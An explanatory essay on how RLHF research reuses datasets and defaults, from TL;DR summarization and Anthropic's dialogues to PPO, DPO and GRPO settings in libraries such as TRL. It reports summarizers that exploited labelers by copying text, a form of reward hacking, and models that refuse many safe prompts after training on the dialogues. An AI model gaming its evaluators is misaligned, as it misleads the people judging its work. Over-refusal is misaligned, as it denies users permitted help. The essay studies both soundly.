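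The "smart copiers" that Ziegler and colleagues trained in 2019 copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time on TL;DR and 98 percent on news. They were selective about what they copied. The Reddit model's summaries started with the post's first three words 28 percent of the time, but only 0.2 percent of the time when the post began with "hi", "hey" or something similar. The untuned model also skipped these openings, so the team couldn't attribute this to the reward model.

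Copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model and found that 26 were accurate from the model that copied, compared with 8 from a supervised model. A model trained with both supervised learning and human preferences copied whole sentences only 6 percent of the time, but 11 of its summaries were accurate. It often swapped names or merged sentences incorrectly. The researchers had told the labelers to penalize inaccuracy and repetition, but hadn't mentioned copying.

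On TL;DR, labelers preferred the copier's summaries to the human-written ones 96 percent of the time. They preferred a post's first three sentences to the human-written summary 97 percent of the time, and slightly preferred those sentences to the copier's summaries. Ziegler's team saw this as a mismatch between the quality it wanted and the quality labelers were judging. More evaluation by the same labelers would not have revealed the problem, because the copier had learned to produce what they preferred.

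A year later, Stiennon's team found that simple copying did poorly on TL;DR, and gave this as a reason for using the dataset. Both studies drew posts from the same collection, so the reversal must come largely from other changes. The 2020 labelers had much more training, and the length limits differed (Ziegler's labelers had seen model summaries of 55 to 75 tokens). Whether copying wins on TL;DR depends on who judges the summaries and how long they may be.

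### The 2020 result and the effect of length

Length complicates the headline result from 2020, a 61 percent win rate against human-written summaries, compared with 43 percent for a larger supervised model. Preference training pushed summaries toward the 48-token limit, and labelers tended to prefer longer ones. Stiennon's team corrected for this by fitting a formula of this kind to the comparisons:

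probability that A wins = σ( a − b + c log(length of A / length of B) )

Here a and b are the fitted strengths of the two models, and c measures how much labelers favor length. Setting the lengths equal removes the last term. If c were 1 and one model's summaries were 25 percent longer than the other's, labelers who would prefer that model 65 percent of the time at equal length would instead prefer it 70 percent of the time.

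The team's actual correction was about that large, lowering the preference for the trained models by around 5 points and leaving the 6.7-billion-parameter model at about 65 percent. Labelers also gave that model's summaries a perfect score for overall quality 45 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the human-written summaries and 20 percent for a supervised model of the same size. The model improved most at covering the important information, which is easier in a longer summary.

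### How the task spread

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023): writing positive movie reviews, summarizing TL;DR posts, and replying in Anthropic's dialogues. All three resemble tasks in the founding papers. For TL;DR, they used OpenAI's comparisons, an existing SFT model from the makers of the trlX library, and GPT-4 as the judge. DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, while PPO's beat them 57 percent of the time.

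Google DeepMind's 2023 work on Nash learning, which seeks a policy that no other policy can beat in head-to-head comparisons, also used TL;DR. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), on replacing human labelers with a language model, used both TL;DR and the Anthropic dialogues, as did Ahmadian and colleagues for RLOO.

By 2025, some teams were copying the DPO paper's experiment rather than OpenAI's. *GVPO* (2025) introduces a method mainly for reasoning but adds a TL;DR test "following the experimental setup of DPO", and its successor, *GVPO++* (2026), includes the same test. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also takes its batch size, learning rate and sampling settings from the DPO paper. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) instead uses the setup from the 2024 reproduction of OpenAI's summarization results.

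Nobody seems to have published a count of how often researchers use TL;DR. In a sample of 17 projects from 2025 and 2026 that used TL;DR or the Anthropic dialogues, at least 12 used TL;DR, at least 12 used the dialogues and at least 7 used both. The sample shows how often the two datasets appear together, but not how common either is in the field. A better source for the dialogues is *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 100 influential papers that cite Anthropic's work. It lists only 16 that used the data, and half of those used it to compare training methods rather than to study safety.

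Papers that name the same dataset may use different data. *RLTHF* (2025) lists 93,000 training comparisons for TL;DR, while *UC-MOA* (2025) describes about 14,900 posts with summaries. *C2-DPO* (2025) uses only posts from two relationship forums.

Researchers reuse the summarization task largely because it saves labor and compute. OpenAI's labels took thousands of hours of work, and anyone can download them. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter policy took about 320 GPU-days in 2020, but a researcher today can use a 1-billion-parameter model and a free SFT checkpoint, as Brown's team did. The summaries are also short, so generating and judging them takes little time or compute.

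Researchers also choose datasets because they are already popular. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) compares four preference datasets, including Anthropic's, chosen because earlier work used them often. A dataset is less likely to become standard if a method shows no benefit on it. The RLAIF team also tried the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, but after they corrected for length, neither human nor AI feedback clearly improved on the SFT model.

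Baselines on TL;DR vary between papers, even though the task is familiar. PPO beat the human-written summaries 57 percent of the time in Rafailov's experiments and 67.6 percent of the time in Ahmadian's, though the two used different models. Rafailov's team said it had barely tuned DPO's beta. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) spent a long time tuning DPO on TL;DR and got much higher scores than Rafailov had reported. A new method that beats a published DPO score by a few points may therefore only be beating a poorly tuned version of DPO.

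### An automatic judge can reverse a ranking

Stiennon's team paid people to judge its summaries. Rafailov's team relied mainly on GPT-4, and checked it against human volunteers. The check compared three sets of summaries with PPO's best ones, which PPO produced at a sampling temperature of 0, meaning that the model always chose its most probable token. One GPT-4 prompt asked which summary better covered the important information. The other also asked which was more concise, because GPT-4 otherwise favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. The figures are percentages of wins against PPO's best summaries:

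| Summaries | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, concise prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47 | 54 | 58 |
| SFT | 27 | 32 | 43 |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 13 | 12 | 17 |

DPO lost to PPO when GPT-4 judged with the simple prompt, but won with the concise one. People also preferred DPO, which gave the team good reason to use the concise prompt in its main results. In the DPO comparison, GPT-4 agreed with people on 67 percent of individual pairs, about as often as people agreed with one another (65 percent). But this doesn't make GPT-4 a reliable judge of close contests. Even with the concise prompt, the win rate it gave the SFT summaries was 11 points below the human figure, and DPO led PPO by only 4 points in the main TL;DR test.

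Later teams kept the approach but changed the judge. The 2026 paper on sharpness-aware minimization uses GPT-5-mini. *Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment* (2026) uses an open Qwen model, shows it each pair in both orders, and counts conflicting verdicts as a tie. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) and *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) use the DPO paper's style of prompt, which asks for a one-sentence comparison and then "A" or "B" on a new line. Win rates from different judges aren't comparable, even with the same task and prompt.

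Companies also retire the models used as judges. *LSC-DPO* (2026) re-evaluated published models from an earlier study on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, using GPT-4.1 because the original judge was no longer available to the researchers. Every preference-trained model scored below the SFT model it had started from, although the same models had done better on two other chatbot benchmarks.

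### Whether rankings on TL;DR hold elsewhere

Several rankings of training methods have held across datasets or tasks. DPO still beat PPO when the test moved from Reddit posts to news articles: DPO's summaries beat the articles' highlights 36 percent of the time, and PPO's did so 26 percent of the time. RLOO beat PPO and DPO on both summaries and dialogue. The method in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) led on TL;DR and also did well on general instructions with larger models.

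*Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) gives a direct comparison. Its authors trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on both datasets, with GPT-4 as the judge. Best-of-N means generating several answers and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest. The figures are percentages of wins against the human-written summaries or the dialogue dataset's preferred replies:

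| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| PPO | 57.3 | 45.5 |
| Best-of-N | 58.3 | 49.0 |
| DPO | 61.2 | 51.5 |
| Value gradient flow | 68.1 | 59.0 |

The four preference methods rank in the same order on both tasks, but PPO improves on SFT by almost 9 points on TL;DR summaries and not at all in dialogue. A team that tested only on TL;DR would therefore be wrong about whether PPO was worth running for dialogue.

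Other results varied more between tasks. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) introduces two versions of a new method, and both clearly beat PPO and DPO on TL;DR. In dialogue, one version only matched DPO. On general instructions, the method did about as well as three existing variants of DPO. Ackermann's reference resets helped most models on TL;DR but gave no consistent benefit on general instructions.

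*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) compared human labels with labels from a much smaller language model. For a 13-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, human labels gave the best result on TL;DR and the worst on the Anthropic dialogues. With two other training losses, a version of the small model's labels gave the best result on both datasets, so the difference between the datasets under DPO may be partly chance.

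Rankings on TL;DR therefore carry over fairly well to other short answers, but less well to general instructions. Even this agreement may be weaker than it looks, because most of these results come from papers that introduce a method, and their authors choose which tests to report.

### What a short summary cannot show

Testing on 48-token summaries can't reveal problems that appear only in long answers. The critic settings that OpenAI chose for TL;DR worked on that task but failed badly on long mathematical solutions. The policy also writes only once and can't ask a question, use a tool or recover from an earlier mistake, so the task doesn't measure how a training method affects those abilities.

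The post contains everything a labeler needs and is at most 512 tokens long. Stiennon and colleagues note that an inaccurate summary is easy to notice and does little harm, and they suggest future work on tasks that people can't easily evaluate. TL;DR is also a poor test of deception, since the model has no information about the post that the labeler lacks. The smart copiers exploited a shortcut in the labelers' judgments, but anyone who compared a summary with its post could see the copying.

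How easy an output is to check may affect which training method works better. Swamy and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with an online version, in which the policy writes 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranks them, and DPO trains on the best and the worst. The reward model learned from the same human comparisons as ordinary DPO, so it added no new human judgments, but the online version still did better. They argue that this is because judging a summary is simpler than writing one, which makes a good judge easier to learn than a good writer. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy chose summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy. If they are right, the advantage of online training could shrink on tasks where checking an answer is as hard as producing it.

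The task also becomes less informative as models improve. Stiennon's labelers agreed with one another 71 percent of the time (chance is 50 percent) when they compared two summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model. Agreement fell to about 60 percent when both summaries came from the preference-trained model.

### Anthropic's dialogues

Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset could fill some of these gaps, because many of its conversations have several turns. It has about 161,000 training pairs, nearly three quarters of them about helpfulness. But Rafailov's team tested only on single-exchange conversations. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps only the last 300 characters of each conversation. The average preferred reply is 73 tokens, or roughly 300 characters, so this cut must often remove the user's question.

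The crowdworkers who compared replies for harmfulness had no definition of harm to follow. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the replies that counted as less harmful. They judged 11.8 percent acceptable, for example because the model refused and gave a reason. Another 44.5 percent were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by writing nonsense, and 43.7 percent were harmful. These judgments are subjective. A second reading of 400 conversations produced only moderate agreement on individual cases, though the overall shares barely changed.

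A harmful reply can still be the better of two, so these pairs aren't necessarily mistakes, and a reward model can learn from them. The danger is in training a model to imitate the preferred replies. Rafailov's team did this because no SFT model was available for the dialogues. *RLTHF* explicitly follows that precedent, and the value gradient flow experiments do the same. *TokenRatio* (2026) points out that the dataset's documentation warns against using it for supervised training of dialogue agents. If the audit's sample is representative, about 12 percent of all the preferred replies are harmful replies from this part of the data.

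Chehbouni's team also trained three older models on the dialogues. When trained on only the helpfulness data, the models refused almost nothing. When trained on the full dataset, they refused 44 to 63 percent of unsafe requests, but also 16 to 34 percent of safe ones. The GPT-2 version refused 92 percent of safe prompts that contained the term "African American" and 20 percent of those that contained "older". The team followed the DPO paper's procedure, including supervised training on the preferred replies, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the comparisons from that of imitating those replies.

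## GRPO as the next inherited recipe

Research on reasoning has largely replaced PPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. It has also largely replaced Reddit posts with mathematics problems as training data. These changes removed several of OpenAI's choices, but researchers began copying a new set of formulas and values, first from the Chinese company DeepSeek and then from ByteDance.

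### The formula and what it kept

Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where they used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. For each question, the policy writes a group of answers and a reward model scores them. The advantage of answer i is:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Every token in the answer gets this advantage.

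Suppose a group of four answers scores 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Under GRPO, the right answer's advantage is 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others, would give 1 and −0.33. These are the differences from the mean, 0.75 and −0.25, multiplied by 4/3. Apart from that constant factor, the two calculations differ only in GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If all four answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

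This calculation has two versions. Lambert's *Lecture 4*, from a course on preference training, gives the formula used above, but the code beside it calls a PyTorch function that by default computes the variance by dividing the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four. The standard deviation is then 0.5, and the advantages are 1.5 and −0.5. The two standard deviations differ by 15 percent in a group of four and by under 1 percent in a group of 64.

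GRPO kept PPO's clipping, although the clipping had no effect in DeepSeek's setup. DeepSeek made only one update per batch, so no token's probability had changed yet when the code calculated that update.

GRPO also kept the frozen reference policy, but moved the KL penalty out of the reward and into the loss, which keeps the advantages simple to calculate. The penalty on each token is x − log x − 1, where x is the token's probability under the reference policy divided by its current probability. The penalty is 0.19 if a token's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and 0.31 if it falls from 0.1 to 0.05. The older formula, −log x, gives 0.69 and −0.69 for the same changes. Both formulas have the same average over the policy's own answers, but the new one is never negative.

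Shao's team used a KL coefficient of 0.04, a learning rate of 1e-6 and 64 answers per question, and gave no reasons for these values. Training raised the model's accuracy from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on MATH and from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on GSM8K. This before-and-after comparison can't show whether dividing by the standard deviation or setting the KL coefficient to 0.04 helped.

### From DeepSeek-R1 to library defaults

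GRPO became popular after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes its popularity to the algorithm's efficiency and R1's success. A companion model, R1-Zero, had learned to reason through reinforcement learning on a base model, without supervised fine-tuning first, and other groups quickly tried to reproduce it. Some, including the Open-Reasoner-Zero team, copied the setup but used PPO instead of GRPO.

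TRL, the library that had carried OpenAI's learning rate of 1.41e-5 into later work, also added GRPO. The defaults changed between two editions of Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation, the older from when version 0.16.1 was the latest stable release and the newer from when version 1.6.0 was. The last column gives R1's own settings, which Hugging Face quotes from the Nature version of the R1 paper.

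| Setting | DeepSeekMath | TRL, about 0.16.1 | TRL, about 1.6.0 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Clip range | not listed | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Longest answer, in tokens | 1,024 | 256 | 256 | 32,768 |

TRL's learning rate was also 1e-6 in both editions. The older page cites DeepSeekMath as its source, so the matching KL coefficient and learning rate were almost certainly copied from it. The library's developers seem to have forgotten this later. Their index of papers says that DeepSeekMath "doesn't specify its hyperparameters" and gives R1's instead, although DeepSeekMath lists both values that TRL had used.

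The clip range of 0.2 scored best on simulated robots in 2017. DeepSeek used 10 for R1, which almost turns clipping off. A token's probability would have to grow elevenfold to reach the upper limit, and no probability can reach the lower limit because it is negative. Most TRL users never notice the difference, because the library makes one update per batch by default.

The KL coefficient matters more. Shao's team chose 0.04 for training against a learned reward model, but many people who used TRL's default had a program checking mathematical answers, where the penalty is less useful. Hugging Face changed the default to 0 between the two editions. It explains on the newer page that recent studies found the penalty "not essential" and that leaving it out had become common practice, with Open-Reasoner-Zero as the leading example.

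The new default has the same weakness as the old one. TRL's GRPO code also accepts a learned reward model, and in Ackermann's experiments with learned reward models, the KL penalty helped at every model size. Someone who trains on human preferences with GRPO and keeps the default settings now gets no KL penalty, a choice based on evidence from mathematics.

Defaults vary among other libraries. Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* lists a KL coefficient of 0, a clip range of 0.2 and one pass per batch, the same as TRL. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, open-instruct uses a fixed KL coefficient of 0.05, and TRL has deleted the adaptive controller it adopted from OpenAI's 2019 recipe.

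ByteDance's DAPO soon became a source of defaults itself. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to use tools while solving problems, cites it for raising the upper clipping limit and omitting the KL penalty.

### Two questionable divisions

In March 2025, two months after R1, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) argued that GRPO divides by two quantities it shouldn't. One is the length of each answer. GRPO averages the loss over an answer's tokens before averaging over answers. In the example above, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If one is 100 tokens long and another 1,000, each token in the longer answer gets a tenth of the penalty. Lengthening a wrong answer therefore reduces its penalty per token. Right answers get a larger reward per token when they are short, so training favors short ones.

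The other quantity is the standard deviation, which in a group of eight answers is 0.5 if half are right and 0.33 if only one is. Dividing by it multiplies the advantages by 2 in the first case and by 3 in the second. In a group of 64 answers, the size Shao's team used, it multiplies them by 8 if only one answer is right. Very hard and very easy questions therefore gain weight relative to those the policy gets right half the time.

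Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH questions with each version. Accuracy was about the same, but GRPO's answers kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped rising, while Dr. GRPO's answers leveled off and its wrong answers were much shorter. Many researchers had taken R1-Zero's growing answers as a sign that it was learning to reflect, but this result suggests that part of the growth came from the formula. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, the comparison can't separate their effects, though only the division by length would be expected to make wrong answers longer.

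The length problem is older than GRPO. Zichen Liu and colleagues found that all five open implementations of PPO they examined, including those in TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, divided by each answer's length, although PPO's formula doesn't call for it. They suspect that the habit came from pretraining code, where every text fills a window of the same length and the division only rescales the loss. If so, programmers carried a harmless step over to a setting where it changes what the model learns.

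Calling the division by standard deviation a bias is more debatable. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) builds on an earlier proof that, with large groups and no clipping, GRPO is equivalent to RLOO with a different objective. If p is the share of answers that are correct, RLOO maximizes p and GRPO maximizes 2 arcsin √p. Raising p from 0 to 10 percent adds 0.64 to GRPO's objective, while raising it from 50 to 60 percent adds only 0.20. A team might want this extra weight on questions that its model almost never solves. But going from 90 to 100 percent also adds 0.64, and fewer teams would deliberately put extra weight on questions that their model almost always solves.

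Hugging Face acted on half of this criticism. Its TRL library stopped dividing by each answer's length, and the older edition of the library's GRPO page already cites Zichen Liu's team for the reason. In the newer edition, Hugging Face warns that dividing by the group's standard deviation may cause a bias, but TRL still does it by default.

### Larger comparisons

By the summer of 2025, papers were giving contradictory advice about nearly every part of GRPO. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the main options one at a time in a single code base, on Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. One author, Shengyi Huang, had helped rebuild OpenAI's 2019 code.

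Dropping the standard deviation made training more stable on easy problems, where almost all the answers in most groups were right and the divisor became tiny. It made little difference on hard problems. The most reliable version subtracted the group's mean and divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which gives every question the same divisor. Averaging the loss over all tokens, as DAPO does, helped base models, but models that had already been post-trained did better with GRPO's original averaging.

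Zihe Liu and colleagues also tested the upper limit on clipping. With a clip range of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, which makes it hard for the policy to take up unusual steps. DAPO raised the upper limit to 0.28, and the team observes that most later work adopted that value. In their tests of limits from 0.2 to 0.32, the post-trained 8-billion-parameter model did best at 0.28 and the 4-billion-parameter one at 0.32. Raising the limit did little for base models and sometimes hurt them. Clipping at 0.2 mostly affected words such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which often begin a new step in an argument, while clipping at 0.28 mostly affected words such as "is" and "the".

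These experiments were short by industrial standards, which matters because a method that leads early may finish behind. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this problem. They fitted each method's results to a curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of problems solved after C GPU-hours, R₀ is the starting share, A is the ceiling, M is the number of GPU-hours needed to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B controls the curve's steepness. Suppose two methods start at 0.2 with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.5 and M = 1,000, and the second has a ceiling of 0.6 and M = 3,000. The first method is ahead after 1,000 GPU-hours, 0.35 to 0.30, but behind after 16,000, 0.48 to 0.54.

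With an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems, dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the batch's and not dividing at all gave similar results. Numerical precision mattered far more, although few papers discuss it and many argue about the divisor. The software that writes the answers and the software that trains the policy calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using 32-bit numbers in the output layer of both reduced the mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs differed by only about 0.02. The placement of epsilon in Adam was also a little-discussed choice that had a larger effect than a much-debated one.

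Two newer losses also reached clearly higher ceilings than DAPO's. GSPO clips once per answer instead of once per token, and CISPO caps a token's weight without discarding the token. But when Khatri and colleagues combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL and then reversed them one by one, most reversals barely moved the ceiling and mainly slowed training. They still advise against leaving such choices at their defaults, because the 32-bit fix made little difference within their recipe but a large difference with GRPO-style losses.

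Even this study inherited part of its baseline. It used GRPO without a KL penalty, in line with other companies' reports, and adopted DAPO's clipping because so many teams used it. The study compared other losses with DAPO's, but none of these comparisons restored the KL penalty.

Most of the newer methods are still revisions of GRPO. TRL offered three versions of the loss around version 0.16.1 and eight around version 1.6.0. *What Broke & Why* describes the variants as GRPO with one or two terms changed. Old defaults can suit them poorly. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* recommends a clip range of 0.0003 for GSPO, because GSPO's ratio is averaged over the whole answer and moves much less than a single token's. A user who switches TRL to whole-answer ratios but keeps the default of 0.2 gets a clip range more than 600 times as wide. The same entry sets GSPO's KL coefficient to 0, citing a comment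 on a proposed code change in another library, verl.

### Mathematics problems and Qwen models

TRL's beginner example for GRPO shows how the standard test changed. The older version trained a small Qwen model on TL;DR prompts, with a toy reward for outputs close to 20 characters long. The newer version also uses a small Qwen model, but trains it on a mathematics dataset and rewards correct answers.

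The combination has practical advantages. A program can check a numerical answer with very little computation and without a labeler or language-model judge. The Qwen models, which Alibaba releases openly, come in many sizes and respond strongly to this training. Zichen Liu and colleagues note that most attempts to reproduce R1-Zero started from Qwen2.5. In their tests, before any reinforcement learning, those models were also the most likely to find at least one right answer in eight tries, which gives the training more successes to reinforce.

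That head start makes the results hard to interpret. The team measured the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version trained further on mathematics, on five benchmarks with different prompts:

| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 38.2 |
| Qwen's own chat format | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples, then the question | 23.8 |
| The format used for R1-Zero | 0.0 |

A base model should need some help to answer a question instead of continuing it, but this one did best without any. The team suspects that Alibaba included questions joined to their answers in the pretraining text. If so, the "base" model had already received something like supervised fine-tuning. When training starts with R1-Zero's format, accuracy climbs from nothing, but much of the gain may only restore an ability that the format had suppressed. Given suitable questions, the smaller 1.5-billion-parameter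 version ended near 40 percent accuracy with all three formats the team used in training.

The same training barely improved a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but it worked much better after the team pretrained the model further on mathematical text. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) cites a separate study that also found large gains for Qwen and marginal ones for Llama.

### Rewards from a coin toss

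A 2025 experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which carry no information about whether an answer is right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME problems.

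With random rewards, right and wrong answers have the same average advantage, so training shouldn't favor the right ones. One explanation is that clipping biases the updates. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, a 20 percent rise, because that would take it past 1, while a token at 0.01 reaches it quickly. Random updates could therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. For Qwen, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which often leads to right answers.

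Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the pretraining data. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. On an uncontaminated set of problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. These results are strong evidence that the Qwen model had seen the MATH-500 problems, but they don't fully explain why random rewards would make it recall the answers.

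A third group of researchers objects that the tilt from clipping is too small to provide a training signal. They also report gains from random rewards in other model families, and attribute the effect to the strength of the starting model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. The outcome differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a math problem came before the tokens, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The paper concludes that a prompt can bring out useful behavior, which random updates then sometimes reinforce. The effect therefore isn't unique to Qwen, though the original experiment found it most clearly there.

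The studies used different prompts, clipping and models, so the cause is still unresolved. Whatever the cause, if random rewards can produce nearly three quarters of the usual gain, a higher MATH-500 score for a Qwen model is weak evidence that a new reward or training trick works. A convincing test needs a random-reward control, problems written after the model's training data was collected, and a second model family. The same problem also weakens some of the evidence about GRPO's defaults, because both studies led by researchers named Liu relied mainly on Qwen models and older mathematics benchmarks.

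### How long the new defaults went untested

Researchers checked GRPO's formula much sooner than they had checked PPO's settings. Zichen Liu's team challenged the division by standard deviation 13 months after Shao's team published it, and Zihe Liu's team tested it separately five months after that. Researchers directly tested DAPO's limit of 0.28 in the year it appeared. With PPO, they took three years to publish a test of starting the critic from the reward model, four years for the λ of 0.95, and six years for the learning rate of 1.41e-5.

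Easier testing probably explains much of the difference. Checking a summarization default properly took human judgments or a trusted substitute, while mathematics runs are scored automatically. Many more people were also examining the defaults, since hundreds of papers on reinforcement learning for language models appeared in 2025. The critics mostly worked outside DeepSeek, whereas in the early OpenAI papers researchers had largely re-examined their own work.

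The exception is the division by answer length, which was already in shared PPO code before GRPO existed. Nobody seems to have challenged it in print until longer answers made its effect visible.

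## Do inherited defaults limit what the field tests?

Researchers have already changed several of the choices examined so far, and some of the others seem to do little harm. A broader worry is that shared defaults narrow what the field can learn. As an argument, it has four steps:

1. Researchers keep inherited settings fixed when they compare training methods.
2. The results of those comparisons depend on the settings.
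3. Some published conclusions about a method, or about preference training in general, are therefore conclusions about one configuration.
4. Researchers are less likely to try alternatives that need different settings or tasks.

The claim about untried alternatives doesn't follow from the other three. It is about how people choose their projects, so it needs its own evidence.

### What researchers keep fixed

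Brown's team kept TRL's defaults for its main comparison of KLQ with PPO and said so. Most comparisons mix copied and tested values. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on TÜLU 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model, and described their settings in unusual detail. For DPO, they tried three values of beta and three learning rates, and settled on the values earlier DPO projects had recommended. For PPO, they tried four strengths of the KL penalty and several batch arrangements. But they started the critic from the reward model, as in InstructGPT, and trained the reward model for one epoch, as earlier teams had. The search they describe also didn't cover λ, the clip range or the discount, which they left at 0.95, 0.2 and 1.

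Researchers tend to tune the settings they expect to matter and copy the rest, but the copied settings vary. Ivison's team compared its PPO code with four other public versions on eight details, such as how the critic is initialized and whether the code rescales rewards. No two versions agreed on all eight, and the only detail all five shared was rescaling the advantages within each batch. Two papers that both report beating PPO may therefore have compared their methods with different implementations of it.

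Keeping settings fixed can also be the right decision. Suppose method A scores 60 at a learning rate of 1e-6 and 58 at 3e-6, while method B scores 57 and 63. At 1e-6, A wins by 3 points. If each method gets its better rate, B wins by 3. Someone who plans to swap the algorithm in existing code and change nothing else needs the comparison at a shared rate, while someone who wants to know which method can do better needs each method tuned separately. Separate tuning introduces its own bias, because researchers have a reason to work harder on their own method than on its rival. Giving every method the same number of trials reduces that bias but takes more training runs than reusing a shared baseline.

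### How far settings can move a result

The best-known evidence comes from simulated robots. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, compared PPO with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the older algorithm that PPO was designed to simplify. OpenAI's PPO code contained nine features that the PPO paper barely described or left out, such as scaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate during the run. The team trained both algorithms with and without such features, using at least 80 agents for each average:

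| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extra features | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the extra features | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

OpenAI's PPO beats plain TRPO by 220 to 501 points. When both algorithms have the features, PPO leads by 242 points on Walker2d, the two are about level on Hopper, and TRPO leads by 224 on Humanoid. Most of PPO's apparent advantage therefore came from features that work with either algorithm. TRPO's lead on Humanoid is less certain, because the team searched for TRPO's best combination of features and gave it one that PPO didn't have.

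PPO's clipping mattered less than its reputation suggests. Without clipping, and with the other settings tuned, PPO scored close to the full version on Hopper and Humanoid but 13 percent lower on Walker2d. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says PPO performed "indistinguishably" without clipping, which isn't true of Walker2d. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) more safely concludes from such studies that "the implementation is part of the algorithm".

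Those robot policies were tiny networks trained from random weights, so the finding might not carry over to language models. But the difference between two versions of Adam showed that a hidden detail can change how a language model trains. A 2024 comparison showed that such details can also change which method performs best.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* why the most successful chatbots used PPO while DPO often had the best results on academic benchmarks. To test whether PPO's settings were the reason, they began with a PPO baseline that used a batch size of 64 and added three changes in turn. They rescaled the advantages within each batch, enlarged the batch, and let the reference policy slowly follow the policy being trained instead of keeping it frozen.

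The team tested each version with a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model on introductory problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises. The score is the percentage of problems for which at least one of the model's five programs passed every test. For Anthropic's dialogues, the team used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and scored its replies with a reward model not used in training.

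| Version | Programming problems solved | Dialogue score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6 | 0.532 |
| PPO, batch size 64 | 18.0 | 0.706 |
| PPO with rescaled advantages | 38.1 | 0.716 |
| PPO with a larger batch as well | 42.3 | 0.716 |
| PPO with all three changes | 44.4 | 0.718 |
| DPO with newly generated answers | 34.2 | 0.678 |

On programming, DPO beat the original PPO by 16 points but lost to the final version by 10. On Anthropic's dialogues, PPO was ahead before any of the changes, and the changes barely affected its score. A team that tested them only on the dialogues would have concluded that they hardly matter.

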